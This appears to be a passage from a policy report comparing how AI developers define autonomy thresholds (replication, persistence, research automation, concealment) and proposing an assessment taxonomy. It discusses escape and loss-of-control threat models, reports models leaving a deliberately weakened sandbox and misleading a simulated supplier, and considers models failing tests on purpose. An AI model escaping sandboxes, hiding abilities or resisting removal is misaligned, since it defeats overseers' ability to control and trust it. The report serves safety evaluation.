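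An AI could even have one of the two research abilities without the other. Clymer and colleagues write that the threshold for rapid improvement may differ from the one for automating most research, and that AI may never reach rapid improvement if better software alone can't bring fast, cheap progress. They also describe a route to rapid improvement that involves little research in the usual sense. A model could follow a fixed method to generate training data, learn from it, and become better at generating the next batch.

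General competence links the abilities to some extent. A system that could replace a whole research staff could presumably install software on a server, and a sufficiently capable model might reach every threshold in the table. But developers need thresholds for the years before such a model exists, when models may reach them in different orders.

Anthropic's policy depends on a guess about that order. Its research threshold is meant to cover energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. It reasons that AI research probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess, and that faster AI progress could soon bring the other threats. The guess is plausible, but if it is wrong, a model could transform robotics without meeting either condition Anthropic checks.

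### Different threats need different safeguards

OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. Against malicious users, it can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or limit access to trusted customers. Against a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot act alone, that the model reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that it has no channel for doing harm. Vetting customers does not stop a model from acting on its own, and a thief who steals the weights can reconnect a model that OpenAI had cut off from the internet.

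The two research thresholds also call for different preparations. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, by the time agents do most of a company's research, its staff should still understand how the company trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents misusing its processors. By the time agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, the company should be ready to tell its government quickly about new dangers and able to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

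Where a safeguard must apply also depends on the danger. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards, such as monitoring, only when it offers a model outside the company. For AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, because a model can speed up research without reaching a customer. Its requirements for protecting model weights from theft apply in both cases.

Some safeguards make sense for only one threat. Anthropic's chief executive wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would give people time to test the model before research sped up again, but it would not affect an agent already running on rented servers.

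A developer with a single autonomy threshold would have to apply all of these safeguards at once or leave some threats uncovered. Applying them all would be expensive, and the developer might have to protect a model against foreign governments even if its only worrying ability was copying itself. The expense would also give the developer a reason to set the threshold very high.

Danger can be defined by an outcome, loss of control, without naming an ability. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. None of these is an ability of the model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether people will lose control of it.

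### Baselines that recede

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement compares how its researchers work now with how they worked in 2024. This gets harder every year because newer staff may never have worked there without coding agents, and everyone else has to remember how long tasks took then. An experiment could take the agents away from some researchers for a month, but it could not restore the habits and research problems of 2024.

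A company could use a more recent baseline, but that can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose AI progresses by 10 index points in the first year and the pace rises by 40% each year, to 14, 19.6 and then 27.4 points. The fourth year's pace is 2.7 times the first year's but only 1.9 times the average of the previous three years, and this second ratio stays the same in every later year. A company that used this rolling average would never record a doubling, even though progress in the thirteenth year would be more than 50 times as fast as in the first.

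Google's phrase "historical rates" does not specify a period, so it could mean either kind of baseline. Anthropic defines its baseline more carefully, excluding periods when AI contributed significantly to research, but somebody still has to decide when that contribution became significant. If Anthropic chose a later date and progress had already sped up by then, the baseline would be higher and the threshold harder to reach.

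Researchers' jobs also change as agents take over coding, with more of their time going to work the agents cannot do. A model that could have replaced a Google team as it worked in 2024 might therefore be unable to replace the same team in 2026. AI could be doing most of the company's research even though no model could replace its staff.

Competitors can also change the baseline. If another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to weaken its own safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other company, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI could still require fewer safeguards for the same model in one year than in another.

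### Ruling a level out and ruling it in

OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because testers may later find better ways to bring out a model's abilities. This is prudent, but it weakens every test meant to rule out an ability, since a model's failure shows that it lacks the ability only if the testers came close to bringing out the most it could do.

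Showing that a model has reached a danger level is harder than ruling that level out, but developers can sometimes do it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity less than four weeks after writing that it could not rule that level out. Cybersecurity is unusually suited to this because a test can closely resemble the dangerous act. If a model finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software and writes a working attack, the tester has seen most of the dangerous ability.

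The autonomy definitions have no equivalent. It would take months to observe whether a model can survive opposition, and it takes several generations of models to confirm that research has sped up. A model that is good enough at stealth might also fail a stealth test on purpose.

Research automation could also make the evidence less reliable. Anthropic warns that AI systems at its research threshold might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and be good at deception. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A single standard of proof for all these abilities would therefore be too weak for some or impossible to meet for others.

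### All of the abilities or any of them

Most definitions combine several abilities, and whether they are joined by "and" or "or" can matter more than the scores. OpenAI's definition of ARA uses "and", so a model has to meet every part. Anthropic's research threshold uses "or" between its two routes, although one route has several conditions that must all hold.

Suppose a dangerous plan has four parts: obtaining the weights, gaining resources, installing a copy and keeping it running. If a model succeeds at each part independently 80% of the time, it would pass a test that requires all four parts 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and a test that requires at least one of them 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴).

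These figures change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | All four succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One independent attempt at each | 41% | 99.8% |
| One attempt at each, and all succeed or fail together | 80% | 80% |
| One attempt at each, and no two ever fail together | 20% | 100% |
| Two independent attempts at each | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| Three independent attempts at each | 97% | Over 99.9% |

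Success at the four parts is probably somewhat correlated, because they all depend on the same model and agent software. This correlation brings the two figures closer together. But success at one part can also make success at another less likely. For example, an agent that raises money quickly through fraud may attract investigators who shut it down.

As with RepliBench's ten attempts, retries help only if a failure does not end the plan and the next attempt could succeed where the last one failed. An 80% score might mean that the model always succeeds on four kinds of server and always fails on the fifth, so retrying on the fifth would not help.

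The choice also determines how a developer can show that a model is safe. If the definition requires all four abilities, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one. But the model can then gain the other three without crossing the threshold, and cross it suddenly when it gains the last. A criminal could also supply the missing part, for instance by opening a bank account. If any one ability is enough, the developer has to rule out all four, and a model that can merely install a copy of itself crosses the threshold. By that standard, some free models crossed it in 2024.

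### Whether replication deserved its demotion

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped using replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Safety researchers disagree about whether that was wise.

Defenders of the change think most of the harm would come through other abilities. A runaway system would have to hack, deceive or help build weapons to do severe damage, and other thresholds cover many of these dangers. It would also operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading people trying to shut it down. To remain a serious threat, it would have to improve as fast as the leading companies while using far fewer processors. If time horizons double every four months, a copy that stopped improving would have one-eighth of the leading model's horizon after a year.

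Meanwhile, companies would be giving millions of other AI systems sensitive work, including AI research. A misaligned model doing this work could cause more damage than one that had escaped, and would not need to escape first. A superintelligent system could overcome all the obstacles to surviving alone, but AI would probably have automated research by then, so a threshold based on automating research would give earlier warning. One defender of this view adds that ARA began mainly as a benchmark, a concrete measure that roughly tracked other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a threat in its own right.

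The opposing case is that replication would be hard to reverse. A 2024 forum post argued that the field was neglecting autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), especially in models whose weights anyone can download. Once such a model has been widely shared, nobody can delete every copy. Cloud companies could restart all their machines, but an agent could lie dormant on a home computer, or somebody could download the model and start it again. Shutting down the internet would disrupt food supplies long before it removed all the copies.

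The author personally estimated a 60% chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control if AI systems could replicate, adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, but expected early versions to be crude enough that society might stop them. The author argued partly that copies which evade removal would outlast the others, making the population harder to control even if nobody intended it. But exact copies of the same weights do not vary, so selection would have little effect unless the copies changed themselves or people released altered versions.

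Much of the disagreement is about whether a runaway system has to keep up with the best models. Defenders with much better AI may be able to contain an old model that steals money or breaks into servers. But a model that can help someone release a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a better one comes out. Clymer and colleagues also worry about agents that escape, acquire resources and slowly improve, which would not need to match the pace of a leading company to become extremely dangerous after months or years.

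Open weights weaken the case for demotion. A company that keeps its weights secure can withdraw a model, watch how people use it and add safeguards later, but it can't reliably do any of these things after an open release. Google can accept weaker security for a model at one of its critical levels if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Since the framework no longer has a level for self-sustaining copies, the ability to make them would not alone require Google to make this judgement.

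Replication was a poor trigger for expensive safeguards on closed models, because simple copying proved easy and did little harm by itself. Developers could still be wrong to ignore replication before releasing weights, because a mistaken release may be permanent, while mistakenly holding a model back causes a delay.

### Developers as their own judges

At all three companies, the people who write the thresholds also decide whether a model has crossed them. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

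A strict verdict can delay a product, so a company has a motive to read a vague definition in its favour. If there are several definitions, the company can also emphasise whichever one its model has not yet met.

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. An outsider cannot test an unreleased model, count the experiments that agents ran last month, or see whether researchers could have done the same work without them. This is a good reason to involve the developer's staff, but not a good reason to give them the final decision. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

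Outside evaluators could also have much better access to AI companies. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's proposal to let them work inside the companies with access like an employee's. They could see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. They would still depend on the company's cooperation unless the law guaranteed their access. Amodei now wants legislation under which a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them.

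Common rules would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being strict. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It has also called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards would help evaluators compare companies' tests, but the evaluators would still have to agree on which abilities to test.

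## What a standard taxonomy of autonomy would include and leave out

Evaluators who want to agree on which abilities to test can start from several published classifications of AI agents, but none covers all the abilities for which developers have set thresholds. This is partly because most of the classifications address other problems, such as how to design a product or how closely a company should supervise it.

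Researchers have not even agreed on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that always follows the same ten steps could meet the first definition but not the second. Lassiter and Bent found no standard collection of tests, so they sort existing ones under five headings, one of which is autonomy.

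The US government began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wants agents to be secure and able to work with one another, and asked for comments by March, according to Pillsbury (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists the initiative as still under deliberation. Security standards might make agents harder to hijack, but they would not define how much autonomy is dangerous.

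The Frontier Model Forum has the closest thing to a classification that companies share. It names three domains of extreme risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomous behavior". The last domain includes both systems that act against people's intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves, although a system could rapidly improve itself while still doing what people intend. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three domains, so a company can leave autonomy out, as Meta did in 2025.

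The Forum also describes four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework: the model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. These features help a company choose which dangers to plan for, but an assessor cannot use them to decide whether a particular model has become dangerous.

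### Autonomy granted and autonomy a system is capable of

Most scales measure how much autonomy people give an agent, not whether it could do the work without help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces such scales back to ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, for how people and AI divide authority over software work.

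Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their levels on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
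| L5 | Observer | Watches, with an off-switch as the only control |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision. A developer could build the same model into an agent at any of the five levels. An agent can also run unsupervised without being dangerous, for example if its only tool is a calculator.

They also criticise Anthropic and Google for basing thresholds on whether an agent can complete a task alone. Suppose one agent earns money by itself and another can do so only if a user clicks "approve". Only the first would cross such a threshold, but the risks are similar. This is a good objection to judging danger by the level an agent runs at, and it also applies to the TrustX framework, which adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Stricter controls still make sense for ordinary mistakes, since a less involved user will catch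 fewer of them.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the pass mark, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

The assigned level depends on both the agent's ability and its design. Suppose the pass mark is 16 tasks out of 20, and an agent completes 9 alone and 17 with a user who only approves or rejects its requests. That makes it L4. It may have needed the user's judgement, or its developer may have programmed it to stop and ask. Repeating the test with a program that approves every request would show which. If the agent still completes 17, the user's judgement added nothing, and anyone who stole the agent could easily replace the user with such a program.

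Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A customer could learn from the certificate how the agent should behave, but someone who stole the agent could ignore the certified limit.

### Profiles with several scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system four scores instead of one. Autonomy (A) is the capacity to act without outside direction, efficacy (E) is the power to affect an environment, goal complexity (GC) is how hard a goal the system can pursue, and generality (G) is the range of tasks it can handle. All four scales run from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems:

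| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The profile captures differences that a single score would miss. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but Claude can affect far more of the world. This autonomy scale would make a poor danger threshold because it measures how little supervision a system needs in its own field, even if that field is as narrow as Go.

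Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (the system can act on the world only through people) or physical. A system with limited power over physical objects scores E.3, the same as one with intermediate power in a mediated environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit none of these environments well, because they broke into real servers without moving physical objects or needing a person to act for them. A taxonomy for dangerous software agents would need a fourth environment, for computer systems that other people depend on.

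Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile changes when a developer adds tools or memory, or puts the model to a new use. They raise but do not settle the question of when one agent becomes a different agent. Safety assessors could avoid the question by profiling the model with the best tools and software they can give it, and recording separately what each product lets it do.

### Four tests for a category

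The tests and the profile below are a synthesis made for this report from the definitions discussed so far. No developer, government or standards body has adopted them. A category belongs in the main part of the taxonomy if it meets four conditions:

1. It names an ability, as opposed to a permission, a motive or an outcome.
2. Testers can measure it separately from the other categories.
3. A model that has it needs different safeguards from one that does not.
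4. Two competent assessors with the same evidence would classify the same system alike.

The third condition excludes many reasonable measurements. Lassiter and Bent describe an index of how well an agent uses tools. It gives 1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with eight best uses, one misuse and one ignored tool scores 0.65. The score is useful to a customer, but a rise to 0.75 would not give a developer a reason to add any particular safeguard.

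The fourth condition is harder to check than it looks, because most models are below most thresholds and assessors will often agree by default. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the assessors agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each place 2 of 20 models above a threshold, but only one model is the same. They agree on 18 models, or 90%. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is only 0.44. They disagree about two of the three models that either of them considers dangerous.

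Applying the four tests to the main candidates gives these results:

| Candidate | Ability? | Measurable separately? | Changes safeguards? | Would assessors agree? | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained task completion | Yes | Yes, mainly in software | Yes | On shorter tasks | Include |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially for open weights | If they fix the starting conditions | Include |
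| Persistence | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Not yet | Include, marked as untested |
| Resource acquisition | Yes | In simulations | Yes | In a fixed simulation | Include |
| Adaptation | Yes | Only within other tests | Not by itself | Not yet | A second score on each test |
| AI research automation | Yes, if it means the work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Include the work, not the pace |
| Propensity | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Record separately |
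| Access granted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Record separately |
| Concealment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not yet | Record separately |
| Cyber and persuasion skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Record separately |
| Consciousness | No | No | No | No | Leave out |
| Intent | No | No | Only through behaviour | No | Leave out |
| General intelligence | Too broad | No | Not by itself | No | Leave out |

### Abilities to include

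**Sustained task completion** changes what a developer has to monitor. If a model can finish a month-long project alone, the project may be harmful even though each step looks harmless. The best objection to including this capability is that long projects are usually innocent, and that the length of project a model can complete mostly reflects its general competence. Both points are true, so developers should respond to this capability by monitoring long projects more closely, but it should not trigger the strictest safeguards by itself. Assessors should state the type of work and the success rate, since changing either can change the result severalfold.

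They should also state how many agents took part. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 agents built on Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours with very little human help. That is up to 30,000 hours of agents' work. Testing one agent on one task would provide little evidence of whether a thousand could divide up a project like this.

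**Self-replication and persistence** need separate entries, because experiments have tested copying but not whether copies can survive for long while people try to remove them. Self-replication is worth including even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped using it to trigger stronger safeguards, because a developer would need to know whether a model can do it before publishing the model's weights.

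Persistence fails the second test, so a strict assessor would leave it out. That would repeat a problem with OpenAI's framework, in which a danger can go untracked because nobody has a good test for it. But if the promise of a future test were enough, the taxonomy could include any ability that someone fears. A fair compromise is to include an untested ability only if someone can describe how to test it. For persistence, evaluators could release copies in a closed network for several weeks while a team of defenders hunts them, and count how many successors each copy produces before the defenders remove it.

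**Resource acquisition** should cover money, accounts and computing power, however the model gets them, including by theft. Many customers want agents that earn money, so the entry should record whether a model can gain and keep resources after its owner withdraws support. If it can, safeguards are also needed outside the AI company, such as identity checks at banks and cloud providers.

**Adaptation** was part of ARC Evals' original definition and has a strong case for its own entry. It is much of what separates a capable agent from a simple worm, which fails when somebody fixes the one flaw it exploits. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites an older view from the textbook writers Russell and Norvig that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns.

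But a model can only adapt while doing some other task, so a separate test of adaptation would largely repeat the others. Testers could instead run each task twice, the second time with an unannounced change, such as a closed account or a moved login page. If a model copies itself in 60% of normal runs and 45% of changed ones, it has kept three-quarters of its ability, while the worm would keep almost none.

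**AI research automation** should cover how much of researchers' work the model can do. The pace of AI progress also depends on the company, so the company should report that pace separately.

Assessors also disagree about the pace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on its newest model. He agreed that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. He rejected only the finding that the model had not reached the research threshold, partly because of METR's recent estimate of the pace at Anthropic.

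The best objection to this split is that speed is the source of the danger, so a profile that omits speed could look reassuring while a company's safeguards fall behind. Companies should therefore publish both records together but keep them separate. With separate records, readers could at least have seen whether Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed about the model or about the company.

### What to record separately

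**Propensity** can fall while ability rises. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used login details or files from outside:

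| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, yet it went outside less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. A single autonomy score would average this large improvement in behaviour with the rise in ability. The gap between the last two models probably means little, because it is about four scenarios out of 1,800.

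The best argument for putting propensity in the main profile is that a capable model with no tendency to break rules may be safer than a weaker one that often breaks them. But propensity measured in a test may not predict behaviour outside it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 flagged scenarios as possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

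**Access granted** includes Feng and colleagues' levels and any limits on what users may ask for. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A taxonomy should give the two identical ability entries but different access entries.

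An outsider who tested only the public product could get the ability entries wrong. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a test of Fable's hacking skill might partly measure Opus 4.8. A model's abilities also depend on its tools, which are a form of access, so the ability entries should list the tools and safeguards the testers used.

Whether to include **concealment** is the most contested of these choices. By the first three criteria it belongs in the main profile, because it is an ability, researchers at Google DeepMind have built tests for it, and a model that has it needs better monitoring. OpenAI includes it in its loss-of-control tiers.

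A taxonomy should score concealment separately because it affects how far assessors can trust the other scores. A model that is good at hiding its abilities could fail the replication test on purpose, so a high concealment score should cast doubt on every low score in the profile. Another reason to separate it is that some autonomous harm requires no concealment from a developer, as when an agent works for a thief.

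**Cyber and persuasion skills** already have their own categories in many frameworks. If they also counted toward autonomy, a model that was good at hacking could look autonomous even if a person had to choose every target. But banning these skills from autonomy tests would make the tests artificial, since a system trying to survive would use whatever worked. Testers should let the model hack or deceive inside a simulation, then record which skills its success depended on.

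### What to leave out

**Consciousness** fails all four tests. There is no accepted way to measure it in an AI system, and a copy that spreads across servers does the same damage whether or not it experiences anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also leave it out. Their definition requires no human-like mental states, because a robot can cross a room without human-like beliefs about it. Consciousness may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI systems, which is a reason to assess it separately, as Anthropic does in the welfare section of its reports.

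**Intent** is harder to exclude, because the law often depends on it and an agent that meant to cause harm would be more worrying than one that caused it by accident. But assessors can observe only what a system does, what it writes about its reasons and, to a limited extent, what happens inside it, and the propensity record can include all of that. Two assessors could agree on every fact and still never settle whether an agent that takes a password from outside its sandbox intends to break the rules.

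**General intelligence** has a better case for inclusion than either, because the abilities tend to rise together. In the Fudan experiments, for example, models with higher scores on a general benchmark copied themselves more often. A general score therefore helps forecast when a model might gain the other abilities, but it is too coarse to replace separate measures of them. A developer that knows only that its model is more intelligent than the last one still doesn't know which safeguard to build. Generality also doesn't always match autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet for autonomy but below it for generality.

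### A worked profile: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The profile below draws on the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model and on the tests described in earlier sections. "Unknown" means that this evidence does not show whether the model has the ability. The rest of the system card might fill some of the gaps.

| Entry | Evidence | Assessment |
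|---|---|---|
| Sustained task completion | Better than Opus 5 at long professional work, according to Anthropic; ran a simulated vending business for a year | Strong; reliability on long real projects unknown |
| Self-replication | The older Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs | Likely on easy targets; untested for this model |
| Persistence | None | Unknown |
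| Resource acquisition | Average final balance of $9,235 in Vending-Bench 2, from a starting $500 | Can trade in a simulation; unknown against opposition |
| AI research work | "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", according to Anthropic; outside tests gave consistent findings | Substantial help, not replacement |
| Adaptation | Coped with dishonest and failing suppliers in the simulation | Some; no separate score |
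| Propensity | Left the weakened sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios; misled a simulated supplier about a rival's prices | Usually stays within limits, with exceptions |
| Access granted | On public release, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology | Level of autonomy varies with each customer's product |
| Concealment | None | Unknown |
| Cyber skill | Rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software flaws with safeguards off | High; Anthropic saw no sign of novel offensive capabilities |
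| Persuasion skill | A version with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns better than Opus 5 | Improving; effect on real people unknown |

There is the most evidence where Anthropic's policy sets a threshold. The company had to judge whether Opus 5.5 could replace its researchers, so it measured this, and METR also tested the model. The entries for replication and resource acquisition rely on an older model and a game about vending machines.

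These gaps are tolerable while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the company can switch the model off. They would matter much more if the weights were stolen, because only the entries on ability would still hold. An assessor who wants to know how bad a theft would be should therefore fill in persistence and resource acquisition first.

Some of the other entries are less certain because the entry for concealment is unknown. If Opus 5.5 could recognise a test and hold back, its research ability might be higher than its test results indicate. The high scores are more reliable, because a model cannot easily fake rediscovering almost 1,500 real flaws, although it may have seen reports of some of them in training.

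It is also unknown whether the profile passes its own fourth test. To check, two teams could use the same evidence to fill it in independently for about 20 models, including several near a threshold. If kappa was low for any entry, that entry's definition or test would need more work before a developer or regulator relied on it.
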